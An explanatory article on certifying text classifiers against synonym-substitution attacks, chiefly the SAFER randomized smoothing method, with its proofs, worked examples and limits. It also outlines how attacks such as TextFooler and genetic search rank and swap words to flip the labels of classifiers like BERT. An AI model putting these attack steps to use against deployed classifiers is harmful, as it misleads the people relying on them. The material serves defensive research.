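# Random synonym substitution smoothing for text classifiers

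## Why is it hard to prove that synonyms cannot fool a text classifier?

Random synonym substitution smoothing is a way of building a text classifier whose answer provably stays the same when someone swaps words for their synonyms. A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Most are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled examples. The smoothing method makes many copies of a text, replaces words at random in each, runs the classifier on them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a mathematical argument proves that no substitution from a stated list of synonyms would change it.

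Ordinary classifiers come with no guarantee that a text will keep its label when a synonym replaces one of its words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive with "discovered" in place of "found".

### The synonym attack

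An attacker who wants such a flip starts from a synonym table, which lists the words that may replace each word. A word and its listed replacements form its synonym set. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, computed their table from word vectors, lists of a few hundred numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" also have similar uses, so the team used vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. They kept at most eight near neighbours for each word.

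The attacker then has to search the table. TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), does this greedily. It deletes each word of the text in turn and ranks the words by how much their deletion lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 synonyms, drops those that have a different part of speech or shift the sentence's meaning too far by an automatic measure, and tries the rest. If one of them changes the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the synonym that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works against a system whose internals are secret.

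Researchers test attacks and defences on a few public collections of text. IMDB holds 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. AG News holds about 128,000 short news items on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The Amazon collection holds nearly 35 million product reviews with five possible labels. BERT is a widely used pre-trained language network from Google. On IMDB, the TextFooler attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only 6.1% of the words on average.

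Reviews altered to fool a classifier mostly keep their original sentiment for human readers. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic search, which breeds a population of altered reviews and keeps the most damaging ones. It fooled the classifier on 97% of the reviews it attacked. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

These attacks still work. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, cut BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, though on AG News only from 95.1% to 73.2%. Some of that drop has little to do with synonyms, since their search also made swaps such as "per" for "the". Large language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable, according to the overview in Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), *S-GBT*.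 Spell checkers catch many attacks that alter single characters, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, but they don't help against synonym attacks, because the substituted words are spelled correctly.

### Too many variants to check

Running the classifier on every permitted variant of a text would prove that the text is safe, but the number of variants grows exponentially with the text's length. A ten-word sentence with five options per word, counting the original, has 5^10 = 9,765,625 variants. For IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues put the median number of variants at 10^31 and the maximum at 10^271. At a million variants per second, checking the median review would take about 3 × 10^17 years.

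Limiting how many words the attacker may change helps with short texts. If a text has L words, the attacker may change up to R of them, and each word has five options counting the original, then the number of variants is the sum of C(L, k) × 4^k for k from 0 to R, where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from L. For L = 10 and R = 3, that is 8,441 variants, which a computer can check. For a 200-word review with the same limit, it is about 84 million.

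Giving all synonyms the same internal representation would avoid the count, but it would also leave the classifier unable to distinguish some words with opposite meanings. Each word must share a representation with its synonyms, and they with theirs, so the groups keep merging. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words out of a vocabulary of 50,000 ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

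### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Since exhaustive checking fails, most defences are tested only against known attacks. Their designers train the classifier on altered texts, run those attacks and report how often it still classifies correctly. Such a defence is called empirical, and a better attack may still defeat it. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) compared a known attack with exhaustive checking on texts short enough to check completely. One network, trained to resist typos, classified 74.9% of sentences correctly when HotFlip, a standard attack, chose up to three typos. Only 25.8% were classified correctly under every possible combination of up to three typos.

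For synonyms, the same comparison gave 76.8% and 74.6%, a much smaller gap, probably because the synonym lists were short and the attack had few substitutions to miss. Even so, in one film review, only the exhaustive check found that changing "provides" to "gives" turned a positive label negative.

A certified defence provides a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed substitution changes the label of a given input. Most certification methods are conservative, meaning that they never certify a text if some allowed substitution would change its label, but they may fail to certify a text that is safe. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence that an attack exists.

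### Interval bound propagation

Two teams, Jia et al. and Huang et al., produced the first certificates against synonym attacks in 2019. Both used interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers.

A word-level network first looks up the vector of each word. Interval bound propagation takes all the vectors in a word's synonym set and records the smallest and largest value in each coordinate, which gives a box that contains every permitted word at that position. The next layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Its largest possible output comes from pairing positive weights with the upper ends of the ranges and negative weights with the lower ends, and its smallest comes from the opposite pairing. Each layer passes its output ranges to the next, until every label's score has a range. If the lowest possible score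 of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction. According to Huang and colleagues, this takes two passes through the network, however many variants there are.

Bounding word vectors with a box can produce ranges too wide for a proof. Suppose word vectors had only two coordinates, with "found" at (0, 1) and "discovered" at (1, 0), and the network added the coordinates and returned "negative" for any sum above 0.5. The sum is 1 for either word, so swapping them doesn't change the output. But the box around the two words runs from 0 to 1 in both coordinates, so the sum can range from 0 to 2. The proof fails because the box contains points, such as (0, 0), that belong to no word and whose sum is below 0.5. Each further layer can widen the ranges again.

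Both teams dealt with this by training the network to have tight ranges, adding the worst-case bound to the quantity that training minimizes. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues could certify 0.1% of reviews for a normally trained convolutional network (a fairly simple design that scans short runs of words) and 74.2% when they trained it with the bound. The network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

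So the proof constrains how one builds and trains the network. It also depends on the architecture, because each kind of operation needs its own rule for ranges. Jia and colleagues had to derive new rules for multiplication and for softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions. Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models, were not covered until *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), and progress since then has been slow. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) still describe the field as at a very early stage. They tested networks of up to six layers (the standard BERT has twelve) and let only one word vary at a time. Their more precise method took about 16 minutes per problem on six-layer networks for one of their two datasets.

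Part of the difficulty, according to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), is that a method that bounds one operation at a time adds up the worst case of each operation, although no single input may produce all of them together. Ataei shows how to efficiently compute the exact worst case over a list of substitutions for a single attention head, the component a transformer uses to combine information from different words. The result does not extend to heads in combination, and GPT-2 small, an early and modest language model, has 144 of them.

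The box method also needs one vector per word at a fixed position, but BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and other networks process text letter by letter. Huang and colleagues could certify a letter-level network against typos because each typo replaces one letter with another. Replacing "found" with "discovered" adds five letters and shifts everything after it, so the boxes no longer line up.

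### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does not require looking inside the network. It began with PixelDP, a defence for image classifiers. The proof for PixelDP came from differential privacy, the mathematics of limiting how much one person's data can alter a published result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved a guarantee for the version with Gaussian noise that nobody can strengthen without knowing more about the classifier.

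Smoothing starts with any trained classifier, called the base classifier. To label an image, the method makes many copies and adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel of each copy. A label's vote share is the probability that the base classifier assigns that label to a random noisy copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share.

A proof is possible for images because, if an attacker shifts the image slightly, most noisy copies of the shifted image could equally well have come from the original. The same base classifier labels both sets of copies, so the vote shares can change only a little, whatever the network's internal structure. With two labels, Cohen and colleagues show that the answer cannot change for any shift shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the winning vote share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a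 number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, the safe distance is 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 1.16 when p = 0.99.

Smoothing works with a base classifier of any size, which made it the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs. Nobody can compute a neural network's vote share exactly, so the defender estimates it from n random copies of the input. The certificate therefore has a small probability of being wrong, which the defender chooses. Labelling one input takes n runs of the network. The base classifier must also handle noisy inputs well, or the votes will be split.

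Gaussian noise can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't be added directly to a word. A defender could add it to the word vectors, but most noisy vectors would correspond to no word, and the method would again depend on the network's internals. The remaining option is to replace words at random with other words. Every copy is then ordinary text that any classifier can process, whether it works on words, pieces of words or letters. If the replacement lists for "found" and "discovered" share many words, the random copies of the original and attacked sentences overlap just as the noisy images do.

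*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used this overlap to build a certificate and applied it to BERT. The definition of the smoothed classifier carries over unchanged. In the notation of *CluCERT* (2025), a later method for large language models, it is g(w) = argmax_c P[f(T(w)) = c], where w is the text, T(w) is a randomly altered copy and f is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label c that f is most likely to assign to an altered copy.

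### Measuring accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a certified classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and has a certificate for. For a smoothed classifier, both are measured on the majority vote, and the base classifier on its own has no guarantee.

Many papers report accuracy under a particular attack alongside certified accuracy. The aim is to know the share of texts that the classifier gets right under every allowed substitution, and that share lies between the two figures. For the convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained for certification, certified accuracy was 74.2% and accuracy under attack was 75.0%, so little doubt remained. They also trained the same kind of network on randomly altered reviews, without the worst-case bound. Its figures were 0.3% and 35.2%, so the true share could be anywhere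 between them.

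## How does SAFER certify a sentence?

Ye, Gong and Liu presented SAFER at the 2020 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The base classifier votes on copies of the sentence with randomly substituted synonyms, and SAFER measures the winning label's lead over the runner-up. It certifies the sentence if this lead is larger than the most that any allowed substitution could take away from it, because then no allowed substitution can change the smoothed classifier's label.

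The defender estimates the lead by running the classifier on copies of the sentence, without trying any attack. The possible loss depends only on the word lists, so the defender can calculate it without running the classifier.

### The two word lists

Each word x has a synonym set S_x and a perturbation set P_x. The attacker chooses replacements for x from S_x, and the defender draws from P_x when making random copies of the sentence. Ye and colleagues assume that synonymy is symmetric, so if "boring" is in the synonym set of "dull", then "dull" is in the synonym set of "boring". P_x holds up to K words with vectors close to that of x (K = 100 by default) and is usually larger than S_x.

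X = x_1, …, x_L is a sentence of L words, and X' is a version of it in which the attacker has replaced at most R words. Ye and colleagues set R = L in their experiments, so the attacker can change every word.

To make a random copy of the sentence, the defender replaces each word x_i with a word drawn uniformly and independently from its perturbation set P_x_i. All possible copies are therefore equally likely, and their number is the product of the sizes of the perturbation sets.

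A random copy usually differs from the original much more than an attacked sentence does. If a word's perturbation set holds 100 words, only one copy in 100 keeps the original word. The copies don't need to keep the sentence's exact meaning, but the base classifier has to label most of them correctly, so Ye and colleagues train it on such copies.

For example, if each word in the invented review "terribly dull plot" has a perturbation set of ten words, the review has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible copies, such as "awfully tedious story". If the base classifier labels 850 of these copies as negative, the vote share of "negative" is 0.85.

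### How far an attack can move a vote share

Suppose the attacker changes the review to "awfully boring story". The smoothed classifier now draws its copies from the perturbation sets of the new words. Say the sets of "terribly" and "awfully" share nine of their ten words, those of "dull" and "boring" share eight, and those of "plot" and "story" are identical. A copy can come from both sentences only if each of its words is in both sets for that position. There are 9 × 8 × 10 = 720 such copies. The attack removes the other 280 copies of the original review from the pool and adds 280 new ones.

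The base classifier takes only the copy as input, so the 720 shared copies contribute the same votes before and after the attack. Only the 280 exchanged copies can change the vote shares. In the worst case for "negative", all 280 lost copies were labeled negative and all 280 new ones are labeled positive, so the vote share for "negative" falls by 0.28.

Theorem 1 of the SAFER paper extends this to any sentence. For a word x, the overlap is

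q_x = min |P_x ∩ P_x'| / |P_x|,

where the minimum runs over all words x' in the synonym set S_x, P_x ∩ P_x' is the set of words that the two perturbation sets share, and the vertical bars count words. The overlap is thus the shared fraction for the least favourable synonym. A word with no synonym but itself has an overlap of 1.

For a sentence X in which the attacker may change R words, define

q_X = 1 − (the product of the R smallest overlaps in the sentence).

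The theorem states that changing X to any allowed attacked sentence X' changes the vote share of each label c by at most q_X.

The proof repeats the same count with letters in place of numbers. The theorem assumes that a word and its synonyms have perturbation sets of equal size, so X and X' have the same number of possible copies, N. Let M be the number of copies they share, and let a be the number of shared copies that the base classifier labels c. Let b be the number labeled c among the copies that only X has, and b' the number among those that only X' has. The vote share of c is (a + b)/N before the attack and (a + b')/N after it, so it changes by (b' − b)/N. Both b and b' lie between 0 and N − M, so the change cannot exceed (N − M)/N, or 1 − M/N, in either direction.

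The last step is to find the smallest M/N an attacker can cause. This ratio is a product with one factor per position, the fraction of the old word's perturbation set that is also in the new word's. The factor is 1 for an unchanged word and at least the word's overlap q_x for a changed one. M/N is therefore smallest when the attacker changes the R words with the smallest overlaps, replacing each with the synonym whose perturbation set overlaps least with its own. M/N then equals the product of those R overlaps, and 1 − M/N equals q_X.

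SAFER avoids checking an exponential number of variants because the defender can calculate the overlap of every word in the vocabulary once and store the results. For each new sentence, the defender sorts L stored numbers and multiplies the R smallest.

The formula can underestimate the change in the vote if a word and its synonym have perturbation sets of different sizes. Suppose that the word's set has five words and its synonym's set has those five and five more. The formula gives an overlap of 1 and so predicts no change. But half of the attacked sentence's copies would contain a word that never appears in copies of the original. If the base classifier labelled all of those copies differently, a unanimous vote would become an even split. Ye and colleagues build their perturbation sets so that synonyms have sets of equal size.

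### Earlier versions of the argument

This proof also works for inputs other than words, because it needs only two uniform distributions (ones in which all possible outcomes are equally likely) and a count of the outcomes they share. Lee, Yuan and colleagues had already applied it to inputs made of continuous numbers, such as images, in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They added uniform noise to every coordinate and divided the space of noisy inputs into regions reachable only from the original input, only from the attacked input, from both, or from neither. They showed that if the original vote share is p, the attacked share can fall as low as p minus the probability of the region reachable only from the original, or to 0 if p is smaller than that probability.

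*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) has an argument in two separate parts. The first holds for any kind of noise and uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the top label leads by more than twice the total variation distance between the noisy copies of two inputs, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for both. The second part calculates that distance for uniform noise that ranges from −r to r in each coordinate. If the attacker shifts coordinate i by v_i, and no shift exceeds 2r, the distance is 1 minus the product of the factors 1 − |v_i|/(2r). Each factor is the fraction of the noise interval that remains after the shift, just as an overlap is the fraction of a perturbation set that remains after a substitution.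 *TSS* (2020), a framework for certifying classifiers against transformations of their inputs, contains the same condition.

The image results also show how the guarantee weakens as an attacker changes more of the input. With uniform noise, Blum and colleagues' formula implies that if the attacker may shift every pixel by a fixed amount, the noise range must grow in proportion to the number of pixels. In text, larger overlaps play the role of wider noise, so the more words the attacker may change, the closer their overlaps must be to 1.

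The proof in the SAFER paper takes a longer route to the same bound. It treats the base classifier as an unknown function and asks which function would give the lowest vote share after the attack, among all functions that give the observed share p before it. The method resembles that of *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2020), a paper that has three authors in common with SAFER. It uses a Lagrange multiplier, a variable λ that moves the condition on p into the quantity to be minimized. After the minimization, the lower bound is the largest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

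(p − q_X) λ − (1 − q_X) max(λ − 1, 0).

The second term is zero up to λ = 1, so the expression has slope p − q_X there. Beyond λ = 1 the slope is p − 1, which is never positive. The maximum is therefore p − q_X, at λ = 1, or 0 if p is smaller than q_X. The optimization can also handle noise in which some outcomes are more likely than others, where counting shared copies is not enough.

### The test for a certificate

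An attack can lower the top label's share by up to q_X and raise the runner-up's by up to q_X at the same time. This happens when every lost copy had the top label and every new copy has the runner-up's label. The lead can therefore shrink by 2q_X, and Ye and colleagues certify a sentence if

top share − runner-up's share − 2q_X > 0.

With two labels, the runner-up's share is 1 minus the top share, and the condition becomes

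top share > 1/2 + q_X.

With more than two labels, a sentence can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose a product review gets vote shares of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 for its five possible labels, and q_X is 0.15. The review gets a certificate because its lead of 0.40 exceeds 2q_X, or 0.30, even though its top share of 0.60 is below the two-label threshold of 0.65.

No lead can be larger than 1, so SAFER can't certify a sentence with q_X of 1/2 or more, even if the vote is unanimous. The product of the R smallest overlaps must therefore be above 1/2. If every word had an overlap of 0.9, that would hold for up to six changed words, and with overlaps of 0.99 it would hold for up to 68. If the attacker could change every word in a 200-word review and each had an overlap of 0.99, the product would be about 0.13. SAFER can certify long texts only because many words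 have an overlap of exactly 1, which doesn't lower the product.

### Allowing for sampling error

The test above uses the true vote shares. But with perturbation sets of 100 words, a ten-word sentence has 10^20 possible copies, and the defender classifies only n of them, chosen at random. The observed lead may be larger than the true one by chance, so the test has to subtract a margin for error.

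Ye and colleagues derive the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent draws is likely to be from its true value. For a single label, the probability that the observed share is too high by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same limit applies to its being too low. The lead is overestimated only if the top label's share is too high or another label's share is too low. With |Y| labels, that makes |Y| possible errors, and the probability that any of them exceeds t is at most |Y| × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for t gives

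t = sqrt((log(1/δ) + log|Y|) / (2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The lead is a difference between two shares, each of which may be wrong by t, so the margin is 2t. The complete test is

observed top share − observed runner-up's share − 2q_X − 2·sqrt((log(1/δ) + log|Y|) / (2n)) > 0.

In all their experiments, Ye and colleagues drew n = 5,000 copies and set δ = 0.01, which gives a margin of about 0.046 when there are two labels. A sentence whose true lead is too small for a certificate has at most a 1% chance of getting one.

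The margin shrinks slowly as the number of copies, n, grows, because n is under a square root. With δ = 0.01 and two labels, the margin is about 0.10 for 1,000 copies and 0.01 for 100,000. Adding labels hardly changes it. For the five labels of the Amazon reviews, 5,000 copies give a margin of 0.050.

### A worked certificate

If the synonyms in the example are the only ones on the list, the words in "terribly dull plot" have overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 1. When the attacker may change all three words, q_X = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.28. When the attacker may change only one, the best choice is "dull", which has the smallest overlap, and q_X = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Allowing two changes gives the same q_X as allowing three, because replacing "plot" does not affect the vote.

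With two labels, the observed top share must exceed 1/2 + q_X plus half the margin, or 0.023. Drawing 5,000 copies gives these thresholds:

| Words the attacker may change (R) | q_X | True share must exceed | Observed share must exceed | Votes needed out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.723 | 3,616 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.803 | 4,016 |

Suppose the classifier labels 3,800 of the 5,000 copies negative, a share of 0.76. The lead is then 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. For one change, the test gives 0.52 − 0.40 − 0.046 = 0.074, which is positive, so the review is certified. For three changes, it gives 0.52 − 0.56 − 0.046 = −0.086, so the review is not certified. The defender can check other values of R with the same vote, without running the classifier again.

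### Choosing the label and saving runs

The SAFER test takes the correct label as given. That is reasonable for measuring certified accuracy on texts with known labels, but a deployed classifier has to choose the label from the votes. If it uses the same copies to choose the label and to test it, it may pick a label that got a high share of the votes in that sample by chance.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this in their work on images by drawing two samples. They use the first, of 100 noisy copies, to pick the label, and a fresh sample of 100,000 to estimate its share. They also replace the runner-up's share with 1 minus the top share. This leaves only one quantity to estimate, but the resulting threshold of 1/2 is stricter when there are more than two labels.

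With two labels, SAFER's margin is large enough to choose a label and test it on the same copies. Overestimating one label's share means underestimating the other's, so the two terms in the error count cover mistakes in both directions. With more labels, replacing |Y| with 2|Y| in the formula is enough. For five labels and 5,000 copies, this raises the margin from 0.050 to 0.053.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple, but its bound is looser than necessary when the vote is lopsided, because it allows the same error for a share near 1 as for a share near 1/2. A standard alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the exact probability of each possible vote count. If all 5,000 copies get the same label, the exact calculation supports a true share of at least 0.999, compared with 0.977 for Hoeffding's inequality with SAFER's settings. In the worked example with three changes, the Clopper–Pearson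 interval would lower the required observed share from 0.803 to about 0.794 for a label chosen in advance. It requires no extra runs, and it helps most with sentences whose q_X is close to the limit of 1/2, where almost every vote has to go the same way.

A defender can also stop drawing copies once the answer is clear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) develops confidence intervals that remain valid however often the defender checks the running count, and another interval that is strictly better than Clopper–Pearson. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its stopping rule needed an average of 531 copies for the shortest attack distance tested, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. For the longest distance, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623.

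The computation required remains a practical obstacle. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that a smoothing certificate usually takes about 2,000 classifier runs per input, and proposes a substitute that takes one. The method runs the classifier on a single noisy copy of the input and approves the input if the result passes a quick check, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set on a separate collection of inputs so that, on average, at most a chosen fraction of future inputs are both approved and successfully attacked.

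On ImageNet, with that fraction set at 5%, the substitute approved 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 1,950 runs per certificate. The substitute needs fewer runs, but its guarantee is weaker because it only holds on average over many inputs, whereas SAFER's test aims to prove that a particular input is safe.

### Why the bound is tight

Theorem 2 of the SAFER paper shows that no proof can certify more sentences than Theorem 1 without using more information. For any pair of top and runner-up vote shares, some base classifier has exactly those shares on the original sentence and is open to an allowed attack that shifts both by the full amount. The top share falls by q_X (or to 0, if it was smaller than q_X), and the runner-up's rises by q_X (or to 1, if adding q_X would exceed 1).

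The proof builds such a classifier by assigning labels to copies. Take "terribly dull plot" again, with 1,000 possible copies, of which the attacked review "awfully boring story" shares 720. Suppose that the defender knows the true vote share of "negative" to be exactly 0.78, so that 780 copies are negative. The worst-case classifier labels copies as follows:

- It labels all 280 lost copies negative.
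- It labels 500 of the 720 shared copies negative and the other 220 positive.
- It labels all 280 new copies positive.

On the original review, this classifier produces 280 + 500 = 780 negative votes, matching the defender's count. On the attacked review, it produces 500 negative and 220 + 280 = 500 positive votes, a tie. If the original count were 770, the same construction would leave 490 negative and 510 positive votes, changing the label. If it were 790, Theorem 1 would guarantee at least 510 negative votes for any classifier. Therefore, 0.78 is the lowest possible threshold for a defender who knows only the vote share.

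The general construction works the same way. Let p_A be the top label's share and p_B the runner-up's, and suppose that p_A is at least q_X and that p_B + q_X is at most 1. The classifier gives the top label to every lost copy and the runner-up's label to every new one. It also gives the top label to shared copies making up p_A − q_X of the total, the runner-up's label to shared copies making up p_B, and other labels to any shared copies left over. There are always enough shared copies, because they make up 1 − q_X of the total and p_A + p_B is at most 1.

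If p_A is smaller than q_X, the classifier assigns the top label only to lost copies, so the attack removes every vote for that label.

The first case of the published proof contains a misprint. The formula gives the top label to the intersection of the lost copies with a set of shared copies, but that intersection is empty, and the formula should use the union instead. The appendix also uses S_X for the possible random copies of a sentence, whereas the main text uses it for the sentences available to the attacker.

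The bound is tight only in the sense that no proof can derive a better one from just the classifier's two vote shares on the original sentence. The theorem doesn't imply that a real classifier comes close to the worst case.

The attacked review can't produce copies that contain the one word that "terribly" has in its perturbation set and "awfully" lacks, or either of the two words that "dull" has and "boring" lacks. The worst-case classifier labels a copy negative whenever one of those three words appears, and positive whenever one of the three words that only the attacked review can draw appears. Classifiers do react too strongly to individual words, which is why synonym attacks work. But to match the worst case, a classifier trained on random copies would have to treat two groups of similar words in opposite ways, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

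For images with Gaussian noise, the worst case is less contrived. Cohen and colleagues show that it is a linear classifier whose flat boundary between the two labels is at right angles to the attacker's shift. If the base classifier is linear, their certificate gives the exact distance at which the label changes.

### What more information would buy

A defender who knew how the base classifier votes on the lost copies could often give a stronger guarantee. In the case with 780 negative copies, if the lost copies were negative at the same rate as the rest, about 218 of the 280 would be negative, leaving about 562 negative votes among the shared copies. Even if all 280 new copies were positive, "negative" would win by 562 to 438, whereas the standard test cannot rule out a tie.

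Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, develop this idea for images. The standard certificate for uniform noise uses no information about inputs outside the range of the noise, so it must cover the worst case, in which the classifier mislabels all of them and correctly labels every noisy copy lost in the shift. They show that a defender can make the certificate less conservative by measuring vote shares under several additional noise distributions. Predictions still use the original noise, so accuracy on unaltered images stays the same.

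They also tested how often the standard certificate is too cautious. If the certificate is exact for an image, the top label's vote share must fall as the noise range widens. When they widened the range slightly on CIFAR-10, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a better certificate was possible for those images.

With enough additional noise distributions, the certificate can come as close as desired to the classifier's true worst case. But the number required generally grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, unless the defender knows something about the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. Lee and colleagues tighten their guarantees in a similar way for decision trees, whose structure is simple enough to use in the proof.

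In text, too, the set of lost copies differs for each attacked sentence, and the number of attacked sentences grows exponentially with R. Checking the votes on each set separately would require the enumeration that smoothing is meant to avoid. SAFER's bound is cautious because it uses one vote, on the original sentence, to cover every attack on the list.

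## What exactly does the certificate promise?

For a certified text, SAFER guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the smoothed classifier's label will not change if an attacker replaces any R or fewer words with any words from their synonym sets.

### Which classifier the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which Ye and colleagues write as f^RS. Proposition 1 of the SAFER paper states that f(X') = f(X) = y, where f is the base classifier, but this is a slip in notation, since the proof in the appendix concerns f^RS.

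The base classifier can fail on a certified text. For "terribly dull plot" with three changes allowed, a certificate requires a true vote share above 0.78, so the base classifier may label up to 219 of the 1,000 copies positive. If each word has one synonym, the attacker can write only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, counting the original, and the base classifier may get all eight wrong. If a company certified its texts but then ran the base classifier once on each to save computation, the guarantee would not apply to those results.

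Some systems average the base classifier's raw scores over the copies instead of counting votes, which also loses the guarantee. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, attacked both versions of SAFER on AG News with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack was 78.6% with votes and 26.1% with averaged scores. They explain that SAFER's votes are often nearly unanimous, so changing one word barely moves the count and a greedy attack has no basis for choosing which word to change next. The 78.6% may therefore partly reflect a weak attack.

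### Which changes it covers

The proof covers every allowed version of the text, so it holds even if the attacker has the network's weights, both word lists and the code for the test. In the setting that Zargarbashi and colleagues describe, the attacker may know everything in advance except the random draws, and the defender makes new draws for each input. An attacker who could predict the draws could search the allowed versions for one whose random copies gave a misleading vote. The random number generator must also be sound. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 and misstated the robustness of image classifiers by a factor of up to 81, while the generator still passed a standard set of randomness tests.

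The guarantee covers only replacements on the synonym list. A single unlisted replacement, misspelling, inserted or deleted word, change in word order or paraphrase puts a text outside it. Ye and colleagues leave these attacks to future work. They mention one simple remedy, adding a token for out-of-vocabulary words to every synonym set, but expect that better ones exist.

Zeng and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. BERT-Attack, for example, uses BERT to generate replacements for each sentence, so no list exists beforehand. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random selection of words in each copy instead of replacing them. Its certificates cover any replacement, but only for a few words. With 90% of the words hidden, they report certifying more than half of AG News items against changes to any five words.

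That figure is an estimate, not a strict proof. The formula behind it includes the probability that the base classifier gives the correct label when at least one altered word remains visible. This probability depends on which words the attacker picks, but Zeng and colleagues use the overall vote share in its place, which may be lower.

Certifying against insertions and deletions requires a different kind of random copy. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and certifies against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran it on AG News, 84.7% of items were correctly labelled and certified against one edit, and 14.5% against five. SAFER can allow every word in a review to change only because its list limits the substitutes for each word.

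SAFER may still resist attacks that substitute words outside its synonym list, but only experiments can show how well. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, BERT-Attack reduced an unprotected BERT to 16.3% accuracy on AG News. With SAFER, accuracy under the same attack was 63.4% using votes and 29.0% using averaged scores.

### The same label, right or wrong

A certificate shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier confidently labels a negative review positive, the review can get a certificate for "positive", which guarantees that swapping in listed synonyms won't change the wrong label.

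On a test collection, researchers know the true labels and count only the certificates for correct predictions. Zargarbashi and colleagues report both that count and the total number of certificates. In their tests, one in five of the ImageNet images that ordinary smoothing certified had a wrong label. In *CERT-ED*, about one in twenty certified inputs had a wrong label when one edit was allowed. Users of a deployed classifier don't have the true labels, so they can't tell which certified labels are wrong.

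A certificate also doesn't show that nobody has tampered with the text. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack on images that aims for a wrong label with a strong certificate. The attacker changes the image by more than the certificate allows for, in a way that gives most noisy copies of the result the same wrong label. The certificate is valid for the altered image, but the original lies outside the range it covers. An attacker could try the same on SAFER by rewriting a review with unlisted words until nearly all its random copies were misclassified.

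### What 99% confidence means

The confidence level describes the testing procedure, and δ limits how often that procedure certifies a text that doesn't qualify. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* notes that once the test has run, the certificate is either valid or not, and the procedure guarantees nothing further about that individual case.

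Ye and colleagues tested 1,250 IMDB reviews with δ = 0.01, which gives an average of at most 12.5 false certificates. The real number is almost certainly much smaller, because only a text that doesn't qualify can get a false certificate. With BERT, they certified 87.35% of the reviews and left 158 uncertified. If 160 reviews didn't qualify, the test would wrongly certify at most 1.6 of them on average, leaving about 158 uncertified. So the expected number of false certificates is nearer to 1.6 than to 12.5.

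Even 1.6 is too high, because Hoeffding's inequality overstates the risk. With two labels and 5,000 copies, the exact binomial probability of a false certificate never exceeds about 0.05%, and it reaches that level only for a text exactly at the threshold with q_X = 0. A false certificate means that the proof doesn't apply, but the real classifier may still give every allowed version the same label.

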